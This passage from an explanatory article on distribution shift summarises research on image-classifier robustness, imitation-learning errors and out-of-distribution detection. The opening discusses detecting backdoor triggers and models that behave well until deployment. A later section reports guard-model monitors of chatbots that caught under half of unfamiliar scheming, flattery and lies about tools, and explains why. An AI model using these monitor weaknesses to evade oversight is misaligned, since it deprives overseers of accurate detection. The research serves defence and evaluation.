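The second factor is the main obstacle. The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody has, so it needs evidence from inside the model. QLD, an early attempt at this, estimates the probability of an output without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give a theoretical example of why this could work. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled code of fixed length), finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate that code's probability by treating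 the codes as random. An estimate made this way would miss a deliberately planted trigger, unless the estimator could detect the relevant structure in the model.

Wu and Hilton also suggest a test for models that behave well only until deployment. The researcher would define a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe under it. This avoids having to decide which inputs are realistic, but it creates two other difficulties. The estimator would have to detect extremely small probabilities, because such a wide distribution gives any particular input almost no weight. The researcher would also need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident on the many nonsense inputs the distribution would include.

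## How a wrong definition shows itself after deployment

When phones produce 60% of the skin classifier's photographs instead of the expected 5%, anyone who counts the first 20 uploads will notice. Other mistakes in the definition take longer to find, and some barely affect the figures the developer is watching. There are six common kinds of mistake.

| What went wrong | Example for the skin classifier |
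|---|---|
| The definition left out a group of inputs | Parents upload photographs of their children's moles, although the definition covers only adults |
| It gave the wrong proportions | Phones supply 60% of the photographs instead of 5% |
| The inputs drifted over time | A new generation of phones sharpens edges automatically |
| A filter removed hard cases | An engineer deleted blurred photographs from the records |
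| Users changed their behaviour because the system exists | Patients who can get an instant answer photograph every mole they have |
| The system's own actions led to new inputs | The app rejects a photograph, so the patient zooms in until it accepts one that cuts off the edge of the lesion |

A change in users' behaviour can do harm without raising the average error. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of suspicious lesions and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. If 5% of the lesions are suspicious, the average error is 5.25% and about half of the alarms are correct. If patients then start uploading every mole and only 1% of the lesions are suspicious, the average error falls slightly, to 5.05%, but only about 15% of the alarms are correct. The dermatologists who follow up the alarms would notice the change long before anyone monitoring the average error.

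### Why tests before release miss the mistake

Suppose that 10% of uploaded photographs are blurred, and that the classifier mislabels 30% of blurred photographs and 5% of sharp ones. The real error rate is 7.5%. If an engineer has deleted the blurred photographs from the records, the test will show an error rate of about 5%.

The developer's other checks use the same records. Learning about blurred photographs adds nothing to the score of a probe that uses EPIG if all its target inputs are sharp. The developer might also set a threshold to flag the strangest 1% of natural photographs. It will flag about 1% of the sharp photographs held back for testing, as intended. The results from the test set, the probe and the threshold seem to agree, but all three rely on records that leave out blurred photographs.

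To find the real error rate, the developer needs information from outside the cleaned records, such as the deleted files or a new set of photographs that someone else has collected. Another clinic, whose patients never send blurred photographs, could have identical records after the engineer's cleaning. Any calculation from those records would give the same answer for both clinics, although the real error rate is 7.5% at one and 5% at the other.

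### A second test set for ImageNet

Researchers have rarely collected a test set twice to see whether the results agree. The best-known attempt used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They showed paid workers 48 photographs at a time and asked them to select those containing a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 categories, the researchers sampled ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those in the original test set.

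Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 photographs, chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

Recht and colleagues found that each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and that the ranking of the models hardly changed. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the particular photographs in the old set, gains on the old test should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new one. The researchers concluded instead that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

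To illustrate how this could happen, they give each model a skill s and each photograph a difficulty. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then in their model

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose σ is 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. A model that scored 82.8% would then score 72.4%, and one that scored 56.5% would score 42.4%. The real figures for the oldest neural network in the study, AlexNet, were 56.5% and 44.0%. Recht and colleagues warn against treating this as the true explanation, but in such a model a shift of half a standard deviation is enough to produce the drop.

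They also made two easier test sets from the same pool of photographs by changing how they used the workers' selections.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take only those that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

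The researchers removed incorrectly labelled photographs from all three sets. Average accuracy can vary by 14 points among test sets that satisfy the definition "correctly labelled Flickr photographs of these 1,000 objects", even though it sounds precise. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few similar ones.

### The error in the matching

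The drop in accuracy on the matched test set puzzled people because its photographs should not have been harder. Workers had selected them 73% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the originals. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to the small number of workers who had judged each photograph.

They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose someone has a pile of coins that always land heads and wants to find matching coins in a pile of fair ones. They flip each fair coin ten times and keep any that land heads every time. About one in 1,000 will pass, but it is still a fair coin, as another ten flips would probably show. Similarly, some hard photographs in the Flickr pool had high selection frequencies because the workers who judged them happened to be generous. The original ImageNet photographs had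 already been selected for quality, so a high selection frequency for one of them was less likely to be luck.

In a simplified version of the process, the new test set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. With the values Engstrom and colleagues use in an illustration, 29% of the new test set is distributed like the unfiltered pool when ten workers make the judgements, and 9% when 40 workers do.

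Forty new workers judged each photograph, and the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new photographs. Both figures are higher than before, perhaps because these workers were screened. After correction for the bias, only an estimated 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

The models had therefore performed better on new photographs than the first result suggested. Recht and colleagues had compared the difficulty of the two sets using the same readings they had used to choose the photographs, so random error in those readings affected both the selection and the comparison. The developer of the skin classifier would make the same mistake by filtering photographs with a quality score and then citing their high average score as evidence of their quality.

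### Photographs chosen because a model failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) deliberately collected hard photographs for *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They picked 200 ImageNet categories for which mistakes would be embarrassing, such as confusing a Persian cat with a candle, and downloaded photographs from public websites. They then ran two versions of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ten crops of each photograph, and deleted the photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct answer more than 15% confidence. They reviewed the rest and kept clear, correctly labelled photographs of a single object. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs and kept 80, although they could have kept hundreds more.

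ImageNet-A is a test set of 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so the informative results come from other networks. DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, while ordinary networks usually get over 90% on normal photographs of the same categories. If DenseNet-121's mistakes were independent of ResNet-50's, it would have scored near 90%, so the networks evidently share weaknesses. For example, classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels.

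Larger networks did only slightly better, with ResNeXt-101 reaching 7.3%. Training a smaller network, ResNeXt-50, to resist tiny pixel changes raised its score from 1.3% to 2.7% but cut its accuracy on normal photographs from 89.2% to 81.9%. This supports the doubts of Gilmer and colleagues about whether resistance to such changes helps with real inputs.

Whether these photographs are natural depends on whether the definition includes how often each input occurs. Someone took and uploaded each one, so they belong to the support of any definition that covers real photographs of these objects. But as a sample, they are nothing like what a classifier would receive. The 2% can't be used to predict accuracy in use, and importance sampling can't correct it, because nobody knows how likely the reviewers were to pick each photograph.

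The test is also biased against ResNet-50, the network used to select its photographs. If two equally good networks make different mistakes and a tester keeps only the photographs that one of them gets wrong, that network scores zero, while the other may do well. ImageNet-A is therefore more useful for finding failures than for ranking models. After finding the confusion over hummingbird feeders, for instance, a tester can use an ordinary sample to estimate how often feeders appear.

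### How newer models do

Many of these photographs no longer cause difficulty. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Perception Encoder* that Meta's largest model of that name gets 92.6% on ImageNet-A. It learned from 5.4 billion web images paired with text, without training specifically on ImageNet's categories. It also gets 85.4% on the original ImageNet test and 80.2% on the replication, so the gap between those two is now about 5 points. Its ImageNet-A score is higher partly because that test has only 200 categories to choose from. The test photographs came from public websites, so some may have been in the training data.

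A photograph that fooled a network in 2019 may be easy for a later one, so testers have to keep looking for new failures. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. They asked whether photographs of everyday scenes and city streets contained common objects, such as cars. They put a pair of photograph and object in the hard group if two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, both scored it as a poor match. The objects in this group tend to be in the background or look unusual.

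Most models were 20 to 30 points less accurate on the hard group than on ordinary pairs (26 points for GPT-4o). Several models found about 90% of the objects in the ordinary pairs, but that share fell by 26 to 43 points in the hard group. In a self-driving car, this could mean missing a pedestrian. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on the hard group by about 10 points for three of them, but did not close the gap.

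GPT-4o and the other models in this test are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better. Lin and colleagues also chose the hard cases by looking for poor scores from particular models, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how often drivers or patients would encounter such cases. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of similar models on natural but difficult images, still concludes that their image-processing components need to become more robust.

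### Why confidence can stay high

One might hope that the skin classifier would at least become less confident when it receives unfamiliar photographs. Most classifiers calculate a score z for each category and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 over the categories it knows, so "none of these" gets no probability unless the developer makes it a category. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the categories' scores. With two categories, a difference of 2 gives 88% confidence and a difference of 4 gives 98%. If an unfamiliar photograph has an unusually strong version of one familiar feature, the difference can be larger than for any photograph in training.

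A classifier's confidence can also be correct for the training data and wrong for the new inputs. Suppose 95% of lesions with a very dark, uneven border in the clinic's records are suspicious. A well-trained classifier gives such a lesion a 95% chance of being suspicious, and a test on more clinic photographs confirms the figure. A patient then draws the same border around a harmless mole with an eyebrow pencil. The classifier gives 95% again, because nothing in its training connected that kind of border with pencils.

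Tamang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of training for low average error, because a model can rely on features that merely accompany the right answer in the training data. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a network classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the photograph contained no pumpkin or carved face.

Hendrycks and colleagues built a second test, ImageNet-O, to study confidence on unfamiliar objects. It contains 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories that ResNet-50 placed in one of those categories with high confidence. The researchers then checked whether other networks were less confident on these photographs than on normal ones. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores about 17% and a perfect detector scores 100%. ResNet-152 scored about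 18%, and DPN-98, one of the better networks, scored 21%. The test shows that different networks make the same confident mistakes. It cannot show how common those mistakes are, because the researchers chose photographs that had fooled ResNet-50.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* that recent methods score so well on older tests of this kind that the scores no longer distinguish between them. On three harder tests, recent methods that use CLIP all struggled to some degree, and none was consistently the best.

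### An eye clinic and a power cut

A medical system in Thailand received inputs much like the phone photographs in the skin example. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the system in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Google's system checked photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Nurses at 11 clinics took the photographs, often in rooms they could not darken properly. The system rejected poor-quality photographs to avoid mistakes, including 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months.

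The rejections probably prevented some wrong diagnoses, but they also created extra work for nurses and led to referrals for patients who might not have needed them. A test that counted only accepted photographs could have shown excellent accuracy without revealing these problems. The developers had expected poor photographs, since they built the filter, but the clinics had far more of them than the service could comfortably handle.

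In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of confirmation requests had caused a backlog. Some cars stood still in the road and added to the congestion.

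A test on individual junctions could have missed this problem even if it included the right proportion of dark lights. If one junction in 10,000 is dark and failures are independent, the remote workers get a steady trickle of requests, but a power cut produces thousands at once. When inputs compete for the same people or equipment, the definition has to describe how they occur together.

The WildChat forecasts are a measured chatbot example of a group missing from the input distribution. They were much worse for agentic misbehaviour, which the old WildChat conversations rarely gave a model the chance to show.

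### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar inputs

A self-driving car partly determines its own inputs, because where it steers now affects what its camera sees next. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. A good driver rarely drifts partly off the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back onto it. A small steering mistake can therefore put the system in a situation it has little training for, where it may make another mistake.

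*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on how much worse than an expert a system trained to imitate that expert can perform when its mistakes change its later inputs. Let ε be the system's error rate in the situations the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the system's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT². If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number of mistakes would be only εT.

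*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Suppose that the system is lost from then on and gets every remaining step wrong, including step t. That makes T − t + 1 mistakes, so the expected total is

Σ_{t=1}^{T} ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1)

Each of the T terms in the sum is at most εT, so the total is at most εT². The total also cannot exceed T, the number of steps. The figures below are for an error rate of 0.1%.

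| Steps | Mistakes if inputs don't change (εT) | Mistakes if the first one is irreversible | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

A test on recordings of the expert would give 99.9% accuracy in every row. If the first mistake is irreversible, making a short task ten times longer multiplies the expected number of mistakes by nearly 100.

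The bound describes the worst case, but most drivers can recover from a slightly wrong turn of the wheel. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the system itself gets into. If u is 5 and that error rate is also 0.1%, the expected extra cost of a 1,000-step task is at most 5, compared with 368 when the system never recovers.

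This guarantee requires a low error rate on the inputs that the system's own actions lead to, which recordings of the expert cannot establish. Ross and colleagues therefore propose DAgger, a method that involves letting the system act, asking the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, and retraining the system on all the answers collected so far. Developers can then record the system's inputs instead of guessing them, but they have to let an imperfect system act, at least in a simulator.

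*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) questions how often training on recordings alone leads to quadratic growth. It studies systems that use the same network at every step and are trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. The analysis bounds the chance that the system departs from the expert anywhere in a whole task, instead of its average error per step. If that chance is δ, the expected total error from departing is at most δT, which grows only linearly with the number of steps T as long as δ stays the same.

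The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the network can copy the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable for experts who vary their actions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's performance relative to the maximum reward did not get worse as tasks got longer.

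The theory is less encouraging for continuous actions such as steering angles, where a system is almost always slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in the worst case errors grow exponentially with task length, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this.

Language models also receive their own mistakes as input, because each new step of a long task follows the text they have already written. Ross and colleagues cite a simple example of sequence prediction by Kääriäinen. A program that always gets the correct previous answer makes mistakes at rate ε. When it has to use its own previous answer instead, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is

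T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this comes to 4.7 mistakes, although a test with correct previous answers would predict 0.1.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in large language models, which performed worse when their earlier errors were still in the conversation. Asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent turns helped Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, continue for longer, but this works only when the model does not need the earlier turns. A developer who tests an agent on single steps with error-free histories will therefore tend to overestimate how well it completes long tasks. Testing the agent on whole tasks includes the histories that its own mistakes create.

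## Detecting inputs outside the definition and responding to them

Once the skin classifier is in use, its developer can check each photograph for signs that it falls outside the definition, or check whether the mix of a week's photographs has changed. The two checks can give different results. If 600 of the week's 1,000 photographs come from phones instead of the expected 50, the mix has changed, even though every photograph is of a kind the definition includes. A single picture of a child's mole, uploaded by a parent, falls outside the definition but hardly changes the mix.

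### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Gao and colleagues describe checking one input as a hypothesis test with a sample of one. The hypothesis is that the input came from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the detector rejects this hypothesis when the input's score exceeds a threshold. A developer can set the threshold without any foreign examples by scoring natural photographs that the model has not seen and picking the value that only 5% of them exceed. This sets the false alarm rate, but the share of foreign photographs the detector catches depends on what they look like.

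Suppose that 1% of photographs are foreign and that the detector catches 95% of them, with false alarms on 5% of natural ones. Out of 10,000 photographs, 100 are foreign and 95 of those set off an alarm. So do 495 of the 9,900 natural ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or 16%. In general, if π is the foreign share, t the share of foreign inputs caught and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

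| Foreign share | Correct alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of inputs are foreign, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to just under 1% while still catching as many foreign photographs. Published results rarely make this clear because researchers usually report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common foreign inputs are. The AUROC is the chance that a random foreign input is scored as more unusual than a random natural one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

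### What the scores measure

Many detectors reuse the classifier. One common score is the classifier's highest probability, on the assumption that it will be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Another uses the network's features. If e(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is their average over training examples of category c, and Σ records how the features vary together, the score is the Mahalanobis distance

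min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

This is the distance to the nearest category, with less weight on directions in which natural inputs already vary a lot.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the highest probability measures how sure the classifier is about which of its categories to choose, and the distance measures how unusual the input's features are, but neither measures whether the input came from the distribution. Training a network only to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what sets dogs apart from both, so it may confidently classify a dog as a truck.

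In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and then received pictures of dogs. The features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.537.

The researchers then looked for the source of such errors in larger networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on the features of natural and foreign images, which a real detector could not do because it has no foreign examples. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the harder foreign collections from the natural images. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

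They also found that most features interfered with detection. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated a particular foreign collection raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the right ones without knowing what the foreign inputs will be.

Confidence scores wrongly flagged some natural images and missed many foreign ones. Some ImageNet photographs have several correct labels because they show several objects, so networks give them low confidence. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the categories, got about the same confidence as natural photographs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, confidence scores missed more than 60% of foreign images on average across 14 networks. If 1% of inputs are foreign, fewer than 8% of the inputs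 such a detector flags are actually foreign.

The argument also applies to ensembles. Their members disagree less as training data accumulate, but foreign inputs are still possible. In a small experiment with three categories, more training data made detection by epistemic uncertainty worse. Scale helped only slowly, and even with features from one of the largest image models tested, the oracle had an error of over 5% on the hardest comparison.

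### Replies to the critique

Some reported detection failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "foreign" set included a category the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as compatible with the critique, because detectors also fall short of an oracle on clean benchmarks.

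A more practical response is to find out which part of the system is failing. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, does this with a linear classifier much like the oracle. On two of five tasks, this classifier reached about 0.60 while ordinary detectors averaged about 0.52, so a better detection score could have helped. On the other three, it performed at chance, which suggests that the developer would need a different model to supply the features.

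*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers an explanation for such cases. Features that distinguish X-rays from other images would help a detector reject a holiday photograph, but they don't help a classifier diagnose disease when every training image is an X-ray. The paper claims to prove that a classifier that keeps only the information useful for predicting its labels will discard these features. If so, the skin classifier may need a separate filter that checks whether an image shows skin.

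Separate models can detect some changes much better than the classifier's own scores can. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested detectors on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They altered natural recordings, for example by swapping channels or changing the sampling rate, and tested whether the detectors could tell the altered recordings from natural ones. Scores from a classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal mostly did this at close to chance. Their best detector used a generative model of the recordings. It runs the model backwards to turn a recording into noise, then checks whether the noise looks like draws from a bell curve. For the mildest change in sampling rate, it had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.517 for the classifier's confidence.

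This is strong evidence that unsupervised detection can work on single inputs. But Bomatter and Gouk also helped develop the winning method, and most of their alterations affect an entire recording, which may make them easier to detect than an unfamiliar disease. The same detector reached only 0.604 for the mildest filter that removed slow waves.

Other researchers question whether developers should focus on whether an input falls inside the distribution. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar but doesn't affect the task, so a robot that stops for it is too cautious. The paper's method converts an unfamiliar image into several familiar ones that might correspond to it and predicts collisions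 for each. If the predictions agree, the robot carries on.

A developer who wants to prevent mistakes can therefore accept some undetected foreign inputs. But detecting foreign inputs and predicting mistakes require different methods. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at predicting a model's errors. Bomatter and Gouk also found the reverse. The classifier's confidence predicted accuracy on natural recordings well, except at the very highest confidence, but did little to identify foreign ones.

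### A detector for unfamiliar misbehaviour

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applied the same ideas to chatbots. Companies use classifiers called guard models to flag unsafe conversations. The researchers trained their own guard models so they could leave seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data, including flattery, scheming and lying about failed tools. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

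| Monitor | Unfamiliar misbehaviour caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0% |
| Five guard models | 37.1% | 0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Adding either detector helped, but combining the five guard models did no better than using one, because their scores were highly correlated. In one model family, the best combination built on a small model matched or beat a guard model 20 times its size.

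The gains were modest, and no method caught as much as 20% of the insecure code or the lies about tools. Perplexity is an average over a whole conversation, so a few odd words about a failed tool barely change it. The Swahili conversations were translations of harmless ones from the familiar set. The Mahalanobis detector would be useless at this threshold for a company with many Swahili-speaking users, despite its 1% false alarm rate on the familiar data.

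### Limits that better engineering cannot remove

Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved several theorems on when detection is impossible, and noted that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the case where natural and foreign inputs never overlap. Even then, a detector that learns only from natural examples can fail, however many it gets, because infinitely many pairs of natural and foreign distributions fit the same examples, and a new input may be natural under one pair and foreign under another.

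Detection becomes possible if the developer can assume that every foreign input is more than some distance τ from every natural one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples accumulate. If the natural inputs also fit in a region of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

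The number of examples needed can be very large. Dividing each side of a square into ten gives 100 cells to cover, and doing the same in ten dimensions gives 10 billion. Images for the skin classifier have 150,528 dimensions.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible if any blend of two natural inputs is natural and the natural distribution has a density. Images violate the first condition, as Baum and Lang's volunteers found when they tried to label blends of a 5 and a 7. Detectors may do well on benchmarks because the foreign data there happen to be far from the natural data. A developer who relies on a detector is assuming that foreign inputs nobody has seen yet will also be far from the natural data.

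### Training a model to be unsure

A developer can train the model to be unsure about foreign inputs instead of adding a detector. In outlier exposure, the model learns to give the usual answers on natural examples and to spread its probability evenly over all categories on a set of outliers. In experiments reported in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, this improved detection for most unfamiliar kinds of object but not for handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. For the skin classifier, the equivalent would be phone photographs, where its accuracy needs to improve.

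Adding a category for "anything else" has a similar weakness. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra category but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

*AP-OOD* notes that the outliers available for training a detector rarely represent everything it will encounter in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, reports that detectors trained on labelled examples of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs tend to perform better than others, but only when the labels are complete and accurate.

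Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, therefore make outliers from the natural data:

1. They estimate the density of the training inputs.
2. They copy some training inputs and move each copy, step by step, in the direction that lowers its density.
3. They train the model's uncertainty at these artificial inputs towards a high level chosen in advance.

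One approach is to train the model's predictions first and its uncertainty afterwards, so that the outliers can't make the predictions worse. In a simple example, artificial inputs close to the data were enough to make the model unsure further away too, so they didn't need to cover the whole input space.

The method depends on the density estimate, and therefore on the data chosen for it. If the skin classifier's developer estimates density from clinic photographs alone, some artificial inputs may resemble phone photographs, and the model will then learn to be unsure about most of what patients send. A child's mole that looks much like an adult's would lie where the density is high, so the model would stay confident about it. Segonne and colleagues warn that a poor density estimate can put artificial inputs in places where they teach the model nothing.

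Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, call it unrealistic to require outliers for training when anomalies are varied, rare or unknown. Their model has a fixed budget of certainty, which it distributes according to the density of the features, so more certainty in one place means less elsewhere. The final prediction is a weighted average

(n₀p₀ + np) / (n₀ + n)

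where p is the network's prediction, n is the certainty assigned to the input, and p₀ and n₀ are a default prediction and its weight. Suppose that the default is a 50% chance of "suspicious" with a weight of 2, and that the network predicts 99%. With n = 98 the result is 98%, and with n = 0.5 it is 60%.

Charpentier and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, n approaches zero when almost any input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. Photographs can't be scaled up indefinitely because pixel values have a maximum, and the proof doesn't guarantee a small n for a photograph from outside the definition that has familiar features.

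### Tests on a batch of traffic

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. The simplest version compares one property, such as the share of phone photographs. Suppose the developer knows the old share was 5% and wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The developer would need about 150 new photographs to detect a rise to 10%, and about 3,100 to detect a rise to 6%. Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of photographs needed.

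If the developer doesn't know which property to count, they can mix old and new photographs in equal numbers, train a classifier to tell them apart, and measure its accuracy on photographs kept out of its training. If nothing has changed, it should get about 50% right. If the share of photographs taken on phones has risen from 5% to 60%, a classifier that labels phone photographs as new and all others as old gets 95% of the old photographs and 60% of the new ones right, an average of 77.5%. About 20 test photographs are enough to tell this from guessing.

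If the share has risen only to 10%, the same rule is 52.5% accurate, and a simple test on accuracy needs about 2,500 photographs beyond those used for training. Counting phones takes far fewer photographs, but a developer would think to do so only if they already suspected phones. The developer can also learn what has changed by looking at the photographs that the classifier most confidently labels as new.

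Another approach, maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar inputs are within each set with how similar they are between the two sets. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the method can become less effective in high dimensions, where distances are unreliable.

Small foreign groups are hard to find with a general test. If children's moles make up 1% of new photographs and were absent before, even the best possible classifier would tell new photographs from old ones with only 50.5% accuracy, and confirming that takes about 62,000 photographs. A detector for single inputs can do better, even if most of its alarms are wrong. With the detector from the base-rate example, 10,000 photographs should produce 500 alarms if none are foreign and 590 if 1% are. The standard deviation is about 22, so the 90 extra alarms are easy to see. This works only if the false alarm rate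 on natural photographs is 5% and stays there.

A developer who runs a test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm will average two or three false alarms a year. The test may also detect a real shift that is harmless, and because it only checks inputs, it cannot detect a change in the dermatologists' criteria.

### Abstaining or asking a person

The quickest response to an input outside the definition is to withhold the answer and pass the case to a person. Bomatter and Gouk measured the effect of this, using the detector from their brain-recording study and a separate rule that rejected recordings when the classifier's estimated chance of being right was below 60%. They tested on natural recordings alone and on an equal mix of natural recordings and copies with the wrong sampling rate.

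| The system rejects | Natural only: answered | Natural only: accuracy | Half foreign: answered | Half foreign: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Foreign recordings | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Uncertain recordings | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The detector removed nearly all the foreign recordings, while the uncertainty rule removed hard natural ones, so the two complemented each other. But half of the mixed test was foreign. If the share were 1%, only about 40% of this detector's alarms would be right, even though it caught over 99% of the foreign recordings and rejected only 1.5% of the natural ones. (This is a calculation from the table.)

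The right uncertainty threshold depends on how much a mistake costs compared with a review. If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a dermatologist's review, the skin classifier should send an image for review whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. This rule needs a trustworthy estimate of the chance of error, which a model may not have for foreign inputs. Reviewing the 590 alarms in the base-rate example, at three minutes each, would also take a dermatologist almost 30 hours, about 25 of them spent on natural photographs.

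### The case for general caution

Some AI safety researchers want caution of this kind in every system that acts in the world. They argue that distribution shift is inevitable, because the world keeps changing and nobody can train a system on every situation, and that training data can leave the right action undetermined. If a robot learned to make coffee on an empty table and now finds a vase there, it can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase matters. Constant human supervision would be slow and expensive, so they propose that the system itself recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and do something safe while it waits.

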